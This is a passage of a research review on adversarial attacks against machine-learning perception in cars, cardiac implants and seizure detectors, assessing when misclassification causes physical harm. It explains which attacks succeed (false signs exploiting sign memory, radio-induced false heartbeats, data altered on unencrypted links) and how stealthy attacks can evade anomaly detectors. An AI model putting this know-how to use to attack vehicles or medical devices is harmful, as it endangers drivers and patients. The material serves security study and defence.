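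The team concentrated on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to keep the car from recognising it. One of the cars recognised stop signs, two speed limit signs and one both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The researchers used transfer attacks, preparing each of three published methods on two substitute models, for a total of 30 combinations. None of the methods had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. In comparable tests, the rebuilt attacks came close to or exceeded the published success rates.

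The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A researcher drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph and noted whether the sign appeared on the car's display when it should. Every car displayed the unaltered signs on every pass.

Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three passes, and the other 28 had no effect on any pass. The average success rate across all combinations was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

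The average success rate of 6.67% is a poor estimate for any particular car. Both successes came from the six altered stop signs shown to one car model. All 24 attempts on the other four pairings of car model and sign type failed, including those with speed limit signs on that same model. The published transfer rates also did not predict which attacks would work. One of the successful methods had an original transfer rate of only 18.9%, while the method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, although its original paper had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

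### What the cars remembered

The researchers found that some cars store the signs they detect. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, three of the four models still treated the sign as present. These cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took, whereas ordinary tracking software typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds.

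Remembering detected signs suits the task because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards. The cars displayed the limit only as they drove past the sign, by which time the camera may have lost sight of it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect and store it, since one clear detection is enough to defeat the attack, whereas a false sign has to fool the car only once to be stored and later displayed.

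Wang and colleagues put this into equations. Suppose there are m moments at which the car could store a sign, and the attack works at moment j with probability fⱼ. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of displaying a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

The number of moments is roughly m = d/(vt), where d is the distance over which the car can normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If an attack has a 0.5 probability of working at each of five moments, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and showing a false one succeeds 96.9% of the time. The 3.1% is the same as the miss rate of the any-one rule in the made-up detector, because the car stores a sign after one detection.

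Success is usually measured as an average over camera frames, which can't show this difference. An attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second averages 50%. Against a car that remembers the signs it detects, an attack with that record never hides a real sign, because the car has already detected it, but it always gets a false sign detected.

The team then measured the three hiding methods outdoors on the academic models they were designed for. The frame averages ranged from 47.5% to 87.1%. After allowing for memory at speeds of 25 to 35 mph, the estimates fell to between 5.2% and 45.1%. On six other academic models, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. One earlier paper had proposed both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. When the attacker knew the model, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the false-sign attack by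 the frame average. With memory included, the false-sign attack scored higher, at 87.6% against 45.1%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the moments are independent, which is doubtful when the same sticker faces the same camera throughout. If the five moments in the example succeeded or failed together, hiding a sign and creating a false one would each work 50% of the time. At equal fⱼ, hiding can never be easier, because it must succeed at every moment while a false sign needs to succeed only once. How much harder it is depends on whether the moments are independent.

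Even the two successful attacks give reason for doubt. The vulnerable car stores a stop sign once it detects one, so the stickers must have worked at every moment that mattered on three passes in a row. If each pass offered ten independent chances to detect the sign, an attack that worked 90% of the time at each chance would succeed on all three passes only about 4% of the time. Either these attacks worked almost perfectly at every distance, or their successes at different moments were correlated.

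Memory cannot explain the whole pattern of results either. The attacks fooled only one car, which has memory, and all of them failed against the only car without it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and leave open why one product was so much more vulnerable than the rest. The attacks may have transferred badly to the other cars' software. Stored maps are an unlikely explanation, because the signs stood temporarily on a roof where no map would have recorded them.

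The same reasoning applies in reverse to defences. A defence against hiding attacks has to restore only one detection before the car passes the sign, but a defence against false signs has to work at every moment. The effect of a third kind of attack, which makes one sign look like another, would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with the latest. The team didn't test that case.

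### How much the car tests establish

Each test had only three passes. More would have taken so long that the daylight, which strongly affects these attacks, would have changed. Wang and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results never varied, but an exact binomial calculation is still possible. At the usual 95% level, three failures in three passes are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The consistent failures across 28 combinations are more persuasive than the results for any one combination.

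The low speed probably helped the cars, because it gave their cameras many more chances to detect a hidden sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph but only about two seconds at 30 mph. According to the team's equations, signs should be easier to hide at normal speeds.

The researchers estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales by five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands and named the fifth to keep the cars anonymous. The researchers also assume that a brand's other models behave like the one tested, so "at least" seems too strong.

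The most important limitation is that the researchers watched the display and did not test whether a car braked. When a stop sign is missing from the dashboard, the car's complete recognition system has failed, so the attack has achieved more than a component-level success. This is less than a system-level success, which requires the car to do something unsafe, and a driver who sees the real sign can still stop.

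### False signs on the road

If memory makes signs easier to fake, such attacks should work better against commercial cars, and a later experiment supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed printed images where two commercial cars would pass them, ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that wasn't there. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took the images for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

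The comparison with the 6.67% figure is suggestive but limited, because the attack was newer, the cars may have been different models, and the two studies share authors. Both studies measured what appeared on a display.

Ma and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the car could act on the sign. The new image made it stop needlessly in all ten runs, while older false-sign attacks never did. The team attributes this to the car recognising the older images only at short range, too late to affect its decision. A false sign may need to work only once, but it has to do so early enough for the car to respond.

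Simulation results differ on how long an attack on a moving car must last. *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a more robust object detector, cites earlier tests suggesting that a car runs a stop sign only if detection fails over many frames. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some of the frames was enough to degrade driving significantly. The type of system may explain the difference, since *AD²* tested end-to-end driving, in which one trained model turns camera images into driving decisions. Such a model does not have to produce a separate "stop sign" output, which a rule would need in order to count or store detections.

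## When a wrong classification becomes physical harm

An attack succeeds at the component level when the classifier gives the wrong output, and at the system level when that error makes the whole system do something unsafe, such as driving past a stop sign. Most published success rates measure component-level success, because running a classifier on altered images is far easier than driving a car towards an altered sign. The tests of commercial cars described above used complete vehicles but checked only what the dashboard displayed.

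A car's software has several stages between the object detector and the brakes. A tracker passes the detected objects to a planner, which chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Any of these stages may correct a mistake or pass it on. The car's movement also affects the outcome, because the camera gets a different view from each new position.

### Stop signs that fooled detectors but not the car

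A year before the commercial tests, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, asked whether attacks on detectors make a car break traffic rules. Earlier papers on hiding road objects from cars had measured only how often the detector missed the object. To trace how such misses affect braking, the team tested three published stop-sign attacks on four detectors, in five combinations. They printed the altered signs at full size, filmed them from a real road at distances between 45 and 4 metres, and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road.

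A simulator then applied those detection rates to a car approaching a stop sign. If a detector had found the altered sign in 60% of the frames at a given distance, the simulator kept a random 60% of the detections at that distance and deleted the rest. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, and a run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

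The detectors missed the altered signs in up to 71.2% of cases, and in about 45% on average, but the car never crossed the line. This was because of where the misses happened. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the detectors found the unaltered sign in every frame and the altered one in 90.4% of frames. A tracker drops an object only after several missed frames in a row, so occasional misses didn't make it drop the sign before the car had to start braking.

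The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect, because it is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest, from 20 to 45 metres, that detector never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, the study's figures for the unaltered sign give a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack accounts for less than five percentage points of the total. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

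With a detector this short-sighted, the car may have trouble stopping even when nobody has touched the sign. A later comparison in the paper covers three attacks at three speeds but leaves out three of the nine combinations, because it keeps only those in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. Two of the missing three belong to the attack with the 71.2% figure, at 30 and 35 mph. (The paper's first set of results nevertheless lists no violations for them.)

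The simulation favoured the car in two ways. First, it deleted detections at random. If each frame independently has a 9.6% chance of a miss, the chance that six given frames in a row all miss is less than one in a million. Six missed frames is one of the limits the team tried for deleting an object from the tracker. On a real road, misses caused by one altered sign probably come in clusters, which can make the tracker delete the sign.

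The other feature is hard braking. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. Stopping from 30 mph in 15 metres takes a deceleration of about 6 m/s², which the team treats as the car's maximum. In a further test at 35 mph they ran one of the original attacks with this hard braking and with a gentler 3.4 m/s². With hard braking, the car stopped in time under all three of the tracker settings they tried. With gentler braking it ran the sign in 20% of runs under one setting and in 50% under another. The formula gives stopping distances of about 20 and 36 metres for the two cases, so the gentler car has to notice the sign much earlier, at a range where the attack works better.

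### Attacks designed with the whole car in view

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also designed attacks with the complete driving system in view. These raised the average violation rate from zero to about 70% across six combinations of detector and speed, with individual rates from 10% to 100%. With one detector, the car ran the sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and all of them at 35 mph.

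For that detector, the component-level success rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, which is still lower than the 71.2% of the older attack that caused no violations. The comparison is rough because the 62.3% and 71.2% figures come from different detectors, but ranking attacks by component-level success rate could easily place a less dangerous attack above a more dangerous one.

The older attacks were not always harmless either. The team simulated a pedestrian wearing a shirt with a published adversarial pattern, and the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs. Averaged over three detectors, the collision rate was about 7% at 25 mph, 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. The published table has no rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so some of these collisions may be due to the detectors' normal limits. Even so, the claim in the paper's abstract that earlier attacks had no system-level effect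 holds only for stop-sign attacks on a car that brakes hard.

### Three newer experiments on driving

Three later papers also trace the effects of a false input beyond the first wrong output. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, exposed a real car to reflections that its LiDAR registered as an obstacle. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small research vehicles as they followed a track. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, tested driving models that output short written reasoning along with a planned path. Only the first system contains a separate classifier, and each team measured something different.

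| Experiment | Setting | Separate classifier? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahia and colleagues | Full-size car at 8 km/h, and a simulation | Yes, an object detector | Whether the car stopped for something that wasn't there |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small vehicle at 1 to 2 metres per second | No, a network outputs a point to steer towards | Changes in steering, processing time and frame rate |
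| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | 50 simulated drives | No, one model turns images and text into a path | How much farther the car strayed from its reference path |

The LiDAR experiment is the clearest example of an attack succeeding against a complete driving system. The car, a Kia Soul, ran Autoware with perception, planning and control all active and a safety driver on board. Whenever the reflections produced a phantom obstacle in its path, the planner stopped the car. In some trials the phantom appeared only when the car was within a few metres, and the car braked abruptly. In others the phantom appeared well before a turn, and the car stopped for no visible reason.

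The detector sometimes labelled the phantom a vehicle and sometimes "unknown", and the car stopped for both. Stopping for unknown objects is reasonable when the obstacles are real, since a car shouldn't drive into something merely because its software can't identify it. But it also means that the exact category hardly matters here, because falsely detecting any obstacle is enough to make the car brake.

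Yahia and colleagues describe what happened in every successful attack, not how often attacks succeeded. They drove in clear, dry weather with one family of LiDAR. An unneeded stop at 8 km/h is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the team simulated what might follow in traffic. In the simulation, the car was travelling at a little over 25 km/h with another vehicle behind it. It stopped within about a second of the phantom's appearance, and the second vehicle ran into it in all three configurations they report. The result depends heavily on the second vehicle, which used a simple rule to keep its distance and reacted late. A longer gap would have prevented the crash.

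The team also made a real traffic cone disappear from the car's map of occupied space. They report this effect only in the perception software, not in a drive where the car hit the cone. They therefore have system-level evidence that an attack can trigger braking wrongly, but only component-level evidence that it can prevent necessary braking, which is probably more dangerous.

### Changes in steering and changes of path

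In the second experiment, each vehicle uses a neural network that takes the camera image and outputs, instead of a class, the coordinates of a point on the road. The vehicle steers towards that point in proportion to how far it lies to one side. Each attack had ten 13-second runs, with five seconds of normal driving and eight under attack. Most of the attacks require the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle's software. One exception alters the scene instead, using a projector to cast false lane markings onto the track.

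In normal driving, the average steering deviation was 0.018 on the study's scale. It rose to 0.27 with the projected markings, to 0.42 with the stronger of two computed perturbations, and to 0.72 when the team replaced the steering command, although this last figure varied widely between runs. The stronger perturbation also increased processing time more than thirtyfold. Much of that increase came from the experimental set-up, which ran the attack on the vehicle's own computer.

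Delaying or dropping camera frames cut the frame rate by about 75%, but the steering deviation stayed below 0.1. A slow vehicle can tolerate old images because it moves little between frames. If a camera's rate drops from 30 to 7.5 frames per second, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels about 27 centimetres between frames, while a car at 30 mph travels about 1.8 metres. The same disturbance could therefore be much more serious on a road than on the track.

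Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure lane departures or collisions. A large steering error that lasts a tenth of a second on a wide track may do no harm, while a small one that persists may take the vehicle off the track. The study records wrong commands on real hardware, which is stronger evidence than wrong outputs on test images, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeds against the whole system.

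The third experiment tested two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5. They receive camera images and a text instruction, and they produce a path for the car and a line of reasoning, such as slowing down for the vehicle ahead. The researchers altered the text instruction rather than the sensor input. They added surface errors, such as faulty speech recognition might cause, without changing the instruction's meaning.

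The attack succeeded against the first model's path in 72.0% of the simulated drives and against its successor's in 48.0%. A drive counted as a success if the car strayed at least half a metre farther from the reference path than it did with the original text, for at least four consecutive time steps. Half a metre can be harmless in a wide lane. When the team raised the threshold to three metres, close to the width of a traffic lane, the rates fell to 32% and 20%.

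Collisions were rarer still. With the first model, the altered text added about three or four across the 50 drives. The successor already left the road in many drives with the original text, so it is hard to say how much harm the attack added. In some cases an altered instruction even prevented a failure.

Chance may also account for part of the 72%. The simulator doesn't produce exactly the same drive twice, and subtracting the deviation of one unaltered run doesn't remove all of that variation. Two drives with the same clean text might sometimes end up half a metre apart too, and comparing such pairs would show how often.

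Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested the models on predicting a path without driving. The attacker could try up to 100 versions of the text on each of 195 scenes, and a try succeeded if it added more than a metre to the average error of the predicted path. The success rates were 33.6% for the first model and 11.5% for the second. In the simulated drives, the text was altered at random once per step, without a search for an effective version, yet the success rates at a one-metre limit were higher, at 58% and 34%. The gap may arise because the two tests define deviation differently and a drive offers many chances to go wrong. But it would also be expected if small errors add up when a model has to continue from where its last decision left the car.

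The prediction test gives another example of a wrong output that does no harm. The altered text substantially changed the first model's stated reasoning in 83.6% of scenes. In those scenes, the predicted path led to a collision 7.7% of the time, slightly less often than with the original text. When the attack succeeded in changing the path, the collision rate was 15.6%, almost six percentage points higher than with the original text. Changes in the reasoning were largely unrelated to changes in the path, so anyone who checks only the written reasoning could miss a dangerous path or raise an alarm over a safe one.

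### Time, reversal and a safe place to stop

These experiments differ in hardware, sensors and software, but whether an error is harmless or dangerous depends in large part on the process being controlled. The most obvious factor is the time available to respond. Suppose that a detector first finds a stop sign reliably at 25 metres and that the car can brake at 6 m/s². At 25 mph the car needs about 10 metres to stop, so it has 1.3 seconds to detect the sign and start braking before it is too late to stop in time. At 35 mph it needs about 20 metres and has only 0.3 seconds. A 40% increase in speed therefore cuts the spare time by more than three quarters, which would explain why violations and collisions rose steeply with speed in the simulations by Wang and colleagues.

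The important interval after a wrongly triggered response is the time during which the system can still cancel or reverse it. A car that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle can release the brakes when the false detection ends. An implantable defibrillator takes a few seconds to charge, and if it checks the rhythm again in that time, it can cancel the shock.

A classifier that triggers one large, irreversible action needs more protection against a single wrong output than one that makes many small adjustments. Steering is easy to reverse because the controller issues a new command many times a second and each command moves the car only a little, so an attacker usually has to sustain the error over many steps to do harm. A defibrillator shock is delivered all at once and cannot be undone. Insulin falls in between, because a pump delivers it in small amounts but each amount keeps acting after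 the pump has stopped.

Some systems can also retreat to a safe state, a condition in which no serious harm follows for some known time. A small research vehicle on a track can do this by standing still. A car can do it by stopping in an empty car park, but stopping in the middle of a turn may not be safe. The simulated rear-end collision happened because the car stopped for an apparent obstacle, as its designers intended, with another vehicle close behind.

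An insulin pump can stop safely only for a limited time. A defibrillator has no safe state when a patient is in ventricular fibrillation, because waiting can kill the patient, and shocking whenever the classifier is uncertain would harm other patients. When neither acting nor waiting is safe, the outcome depends much more on the classifier.

### Errors that die out and errors that grow

A disturbance can also shrink or grow by itself after the attack has ended. Suppose that a process is some distance *x* from where it should be and that this deviation changes by a constant factor *a* at each step:

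xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ

If each step multiplies the deviation by *a* = 0.9, the deviation halves in about seven steps (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) and falls to about half a percent of its original size after 50. If *a* is 1.1, it doubles in about seven steps (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95) and grows to 117 times its original size after 50. A wrong reading that has a trivial effect on the first system can therefore be disastrous in the second, even if the initial push is the same.

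An attack that continues adds a fresh error *d* at every step, so that

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + d.

If each step multiplies the existing deviation by 0.9 and adds an error *d*, the deviation levels off at *d* / (1 − 0.9), or 10*d*. A system that can tolerate a deviation of that size is safe however long the attack lasts. With a factor of 1.1, the deviation grows without limit and exceeds 1,100*d* after 50 steps.

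The same machine can have both factors. A broomstick balanced upright on a hand falls over faster and faster if the hand stays still, but its tilts shrink if the hand moves to correct them. Engineers call the behaviour of a process without correction open-loop, and its behaviour with a controller closed-loop. Good control can turn a factor of 1.1 into 0.9, but only while the controller receives accurate readings. If false readings show the stick as upright when it is tilting, the controller makes no correction, and the stick falls as it would on a still hand. Tests in which the system recovers from every disturbance show only the closed-loop factor, and a successful attack on the sensors can bring back the open-loop one.

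Driving falls between the two cases. A car that points one degree away from the direction of its lane at 25 metres per second drifts sideways by about 44 centimetres every second. The drift doesn't accelerate as a falling broomstick does, but it doesn't correct itself either, so the car leaves its lane within a few seconds.

### Attacks that no detector would notice

Many systems have an anomaly detector, a separate check that flags inputs unlike those seen in normal use. In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) examined when an attacker could push a process far from its intended state without triggering any such detector. They studied controllers that combine a camera or similar sensor with simpler ones, such as those that measure speed or angle.

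Their definition of "undetected" covers every possible detector, including ones that nobody has built. Call the probability of an alarm during an attack p(true alarm) and the probability of an alarm in normal operation p(false alarm). An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector, at any time, can achieve

p(true alarm) > p(false alarm) + ε.

If ε is 0.01, even the best detector sounds the alarm at most one percentage point more often during the attack than during normal operation. It does no better than guessing if ε is zero.

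A system becomes more exposed as its open-loop process diverges faster and as its closed-loop behaviour settles faster. If the process diverges quickly, a small disturbance is enough to set it off. Engineers want a controller that settles the system quickly, but such a controller also removes many of the traces that false readings leave in the data, so the detector has less to find. The effect of quick settling matters for nonlinear processes, in which the response isn't proportional to the disturbance. When both the process and the controller are linear, Khazraei and colleagues find that the attack depends on the instability of the process and not on the controller's design.

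An attacker who has a very accurate running estimate of the process's true state can come arbitrarily close to perfect stealth. Without that estimate, an attacker of a nonlinear process has to choose between a larger effect and better stealth, because larger deviations are harder to hide. An attacker of a linear process doesn't need the estimate.

The paper assumes a powerful attacker who knows exactly how the process behaves, has enough computing power to plan ahead, and can falsify the camera images and, where necessary, the other sensor readings. According to the paper, physical tricks in front of the sensor may not be enough, so the attacker would probably have to get into the camera's software or its connection to the controller. In the terms used earlier, this is inserted data. However, the attacker doesn't need to know the neural network that interprets the images, so keeping that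 network secret would not prevent the attack.

The theorems also require a system that works well when nobody is attacking it. After a disturbance, its deviation must shrink at least as fast as it would under repeated multiplication by some fixed factor below 1, such as the 0.9 in the example. The camera's neural network must also be reasonably accurate near the intended state. For a linear process, larger errors in that network weaken the attacker's guarantee of staying hidden, but they are a poor defence because they also worsen control when there is no attack.

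These conditions are sufficient for an attack to exist but not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues state that a process that is stable without a controller gains some protection from that stability, but they leave the formal analysis to other work.

Two simulations, neither using a physical machine, illustrated the theory. One was of an inverted pendulum, which behaves like the broomstick, and the other was of a car keeping to its lane at 25 metres per second. The car had two standard anomaly detectors, each set to a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the detectors raised alarms no more often during the attack than before it, while the car moved off to one side of the road. Both controllers used networks that turn images and other readings directly into a continuous command, and neither contained a classifier.

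The theorems apply only in a limited way to a defibrillator or an emergency brake because they assume that the controller's output changes smoothly with its input. A threshold that switches on a shock or a brake breaks this assumption. The theorems also assume that the attacker can falsify everything the anomaly detector relies on, so they don't cover a detector that has one independent reading of the true state from a sensor the attacker can't reach.

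## Evidence from heart, brain and insulin devices

Researchers can't expose a patient to the kind of test in which a car, with a safety driver on board, braked for a phantom obstacle. They have instead tested medical devices in parts: cardiac implants on a laboratory bench, seizure detectors on stored recordings, and a glucose forecast with no pump attached. Judging what an attack would do to a person requires combining these partial results with what doctors know about the devices' ordinary errors.

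### How often defibrillators err by themselves

Inappropriate therapy from an ICD is a shock or a burst of fast pacing given by mistake. *Risk prediction of inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy using machine learning* (Tateishi, Suzuki and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that 8% to 40% of patients receive it. Nearly 80% of inappropriate shocks are triggered by atrial fibrillation or other fast rhythms that start above the ventricles.

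Such percentages mean little without the length of time they cover. Among Tateishi and colleagues' own patients, 25 of 182 (13.7%) received inappropriate therapy over an average follow-up of eight years, or fewer than two new cases per 100 patients a year. The 9.8% rate of inappropriate shocks cited earlier for the newer ICD with a lead beneath the breastbone covers only one year. The patients in the Tateishi study received their devices between 2001 and 2021, so the 13.7% mixes old and new programming and isn't a current rate.

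The study also shows why ordinary errors are a poor guide to which patients an attack could affect. Of the 25 patients whom the device treated wrongly, 23 had a history of atrial rhythm disorders, compared with about a third of the others. The wrongly treated patients' hearts were beating fast, and the device misclassified a genuine signal. An attacker who can create a false signal could also affect patients without that history.

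Before counting the wrongly treated patients, the team excluded four whose devices had responded to electrical noise from a lead. These four most resemble the victims of an attack, because a signal that didn't come from the heart triggered their treatment. If included, they would have made up about one in seven of the total.

### Radio interference and cardiac implants

In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) deliberately fed false signals to cardiac implants on a bench, using radio interference to induce voltages in the leads. With the leads in open air, interference from up to one or two metres away stopped implants from pacing and made them deliver defibrillation shocks.

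Sensing false heartbeats caused two kinds of harm. A pacemaker normally withholds its pulse when it senses that the heart has beaten on its own, so a false beat can make it withhold a pulse that the patient needs. A defibrillator counts beats, and enough false ones can look like a dangerous rhythm and trigger a shock that the patient doesn't need.

The range shrank to less than five centimetres when the team put the devices and leads in a salt-water bath, which imitates the body better than air does. That is at most a twentieth of the range in air, and an attacker would practically have to touch the patient. Foo Kune and colleagues note that a well-funded attacker could reach farther than they did, and they weren't trying to find the maximum range. The bath is also only a rough substitute for a body. The experiment didn't include a living heart, so it shows how the implants responded but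 not how the missed pulses or the shocks would have affected a patient.

The team also connected an external ECG machine to a simulator that imitated a patient in ventricular fibrillation. The machine reported a regular pulse when exposed to interference. The setup strongly favoured the attack, and the machine was only a monitor that could not deliver therapy. This kind of error is still worrying, because a falsely reassuring trace could delay a lifesaving shock.

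None of these devices used a trained model to detect heartbeats, as far as Foo Kune and colleagues describe them. Some pacemakers detect a heartbeat when a voltage crosses a threshold or changes quickly enough. The attack was an induced signal that nobody had computed to fool a classifier. *Ghost Talk* therefore can't show that neural networks are fragile, but it shows that replacing one with a simple rule would leave a device exposed if the rule can't distinguish a false signal from a heartbeat.

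Shielding and filtering weakened the injected signals without eliminating them. An implant can filter out interference that looks nothing like cardiac activity, but it can't remove everything that resembles a heartbeat without losing the heartbeat too. The team therefore proposed that the device send test pulses and look for "responses" that real tissue could not have produced, since heart tissue can't respond to a new stimulus for a short time after each beat.

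According to the 2025 review by Xiao and colleagues, radio attacks still generally have a short range. But newer ICDs with a lead outside the heart pick up a different signal through different tissue, so the five-centimetre figure may not apply to them.

### Heart recordings with no therapy attached

Trained classifiers have failed more dramatically than implants, but in experiments where no treatment depended on their output. The clearest case is *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, the study by Han and colleagues described earlier, in which smooth changes altered the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the network had first classified correctly.

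A changed diagnosis doesn't always change the treatment. If a classifier relabels a normal rhythm as atrial fibrillation, a doctor who believes the label might prescribe an unnecessary drug, but an ICD should still withhold the shock. An attack on an ICD matters only if it moves the signal across the boundary between rhythms that the device treats and those it doesn't. The number of changed labels therefore doesn't measure how often an attack would change the treatment.

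The 74% figure also depends on the altered signal reaching the classifier intact. In the physical ECG experiment by Ono and colleagues, the attack added fewer false beats than the classifier produced without an attack.

Machine learning has a role in defibrillator care, but so far the published example here does not control the device's therapy. Tateishi and colleagues trained models to predict which patients would receive inappropriate therapy. Among 64 test patients, the best model identified eight of the nine who did and wrongly flagged 13 others. Someone who fooled this model would distort a risk estimate, but the ICD would still classify rhythms by its own rules.

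### Seizure detectors and their ordinary mistakes

Responsive neurostimulation, an epilepsy treatment, is the brain's closest counterpart to an ICD. The first such system to work inside the skull, made by the US company NeuroPace, stimulates one or two places where seizures begin, according to the review *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation*. Other seizure detectors use electrodes on the scalp and only raise an alarm, so that a relative or nurse can help. Nearly all the attack experiments use scalp recordings.

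The error rate of the implanted system is hard to define. It responds to abnormal electrical activity that may or may not turn into a seizure, so a burst of stimulation without a seizure isn't necessarily an error. Scalp detectors have clearer error rates. Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, audited a recent neural network on hospital recordings with about 340 seizures. Without any interference, the network detected 57% of the seizures and raised 16.7 false alarms a day.

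About 69% of the detector's alarms were genuine, but the recordings contained 340 seizures in what the reported rates imply was a little over five days of data. For a person at home who had one seizure a week, the same false alarm rate would produce about 117 false alarms a week, while the detector would catch an average of 0.57 seizures. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be genuine. A device that stimulated the brain in response to these alarms would therefore act mostly on false ones, even without an attack.

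Mohammadi and Zarei then computed perturbations with full knowledge of the network. In the worst case, the detector raised 286 false alarms a day, or about one every five minutes. It also detected every seizure under this attack, because it reported seizures so often that it could not miss one. A high detection rate is therefore not evidence of safety without the false alarm rate.

Hiding seizures proved harder. The most effective perturbation reduced the share of seizures caught from 57% to 39%, so about two thirds of the detections remained. Very strong random noise reduced the share slightly further, to 36%, but the two disturbances differ in size, so the results aren't directly comparable. When the researchers blanked out either of two pairs of electrodes, the detector found no seizures. They warn that such extreme tests can reflect a model's strict input requirements. Still, a detector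 that misses seizures when electrodes fail needs a separate electrode check, whether or not anyone attacks it.

The detector's developers had reported that it caught 71% of seizures on the same standard test set. In the audit, the same network caught 57%. Neither measurement involved an attack, yet the 14-point gap is about three quarters as large as the loss caused by the most effective hiding attack. The audit covers only one detector and mainly serves to demonstrate the testing software, so its figures illustrate what can go wrong but shouldn't be generalized to other seizure detectors.

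### Hiding seizures and inventing them

An earlier experiment in Aminifar's *Minimal Adversarial Perturbations in Mobile Health Applications* focused on hiding seizures. It assumes a wearable sensor that sends brain signals to a phone, where a classifier looks for seizures and alerts relatives or emergency services. The attacker knows the classifier and can alter the data on its way to the phone because the connection is unencrypted. The attacker inserts the changes after the sensor records the signal, so they don't have to pass through the scalp or the sensor.

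Aminifar used stored recordings from 20 children and young adults. The classifier was simple enough that Aminifar could calculate the exact smallest change needed to hide each short stretch of seizure, rather than search for it by trial and error. For the median patient, the attack hid 70.3% of the stretches that the classifier had correctly recognised, and for every patient it hid more than 40%.

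These figures are for stretches of signal, each apparently about four seconds long, and a seizure usually contains several. A 40-second seizure, for example, would contain ten. If the phone sent an alert after classifying any one stretch as a seizure, the attack would have to hide all ten to prevent an alert. It would do so only about 3% of the time if it had an independent 70.3% chance of hiding each stretch, but 70.3% of the time if it always hid either all ten or none. The experiment didn't include a rule for turning classifications into alerts, so its results don't show where the actual rate falls between these extremes.

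The automatic response in the experiment was a message to a caregiver. Suppressing that alert can be fatal if the patient needs help, but the experiment had no stimulator, so it provides no direct evidence about devices that treat seizures. Encrypting and authenticating the connection would block the attack as described.

Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023), in *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, came closer to a physical test. They attached scalp electrodes to a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity as the scalp does, and recorded how radio interference disturbed the signal. They then added the recorded disturbance to stored brain recordings and tested six classifiers on the result. Accuracy fell from between 97% and 99% on the clean recordings to between 20% and 88%, depending on the classifier and the disturbance.

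The lowest accuracy was 20% because a fifth of the test recordings contained seizures, and two of the six classifiers labelled every recording a seizure under one type of interference. Most of the errors in the other tests were also false seizure detections. An attacker who only adds brain-like noise may therefore find it easier to trigger a response than to suppress one, at least with classifiers like these.

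Hossen and colleagues rescaled the recorded interference to match the stored recordings before adding it, so they tested whether its shape could mislead a classifier, but not whether a real attack would be strong enough. Their electrodes were also on a surface. *Ghost Talk* found a large drop in range once leads were in salt water, which suggests that electrodes inside the skull would be harder to reach, although neither study tested a brain implant.

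### What one withheld stimulation costs

If an attack hid a seizure from an implanted stimulator, the harm would depend on how stimulation works, which neurologists haven't settled. A burst may stop a seizure that is about to spread, in which case one missed burst could mean one more seizure. Or the bursts may change the brain's networks over months, so missing one would hardly matter.

A small study by Kokkinos and colleagues (2019) supports the gradual explanation. They re-examined brain recordings from 11 patients with stimulators and divided the changes they saw into two types, which the review *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control* explains. Direct effects appeared within five seconds of a burst of stimulation, while indirect effects appeared at least 27 seconds after one burst and at least 11 seconds before the next. The patients' improvement was associated with the indirect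 effects but not with the direct ones.

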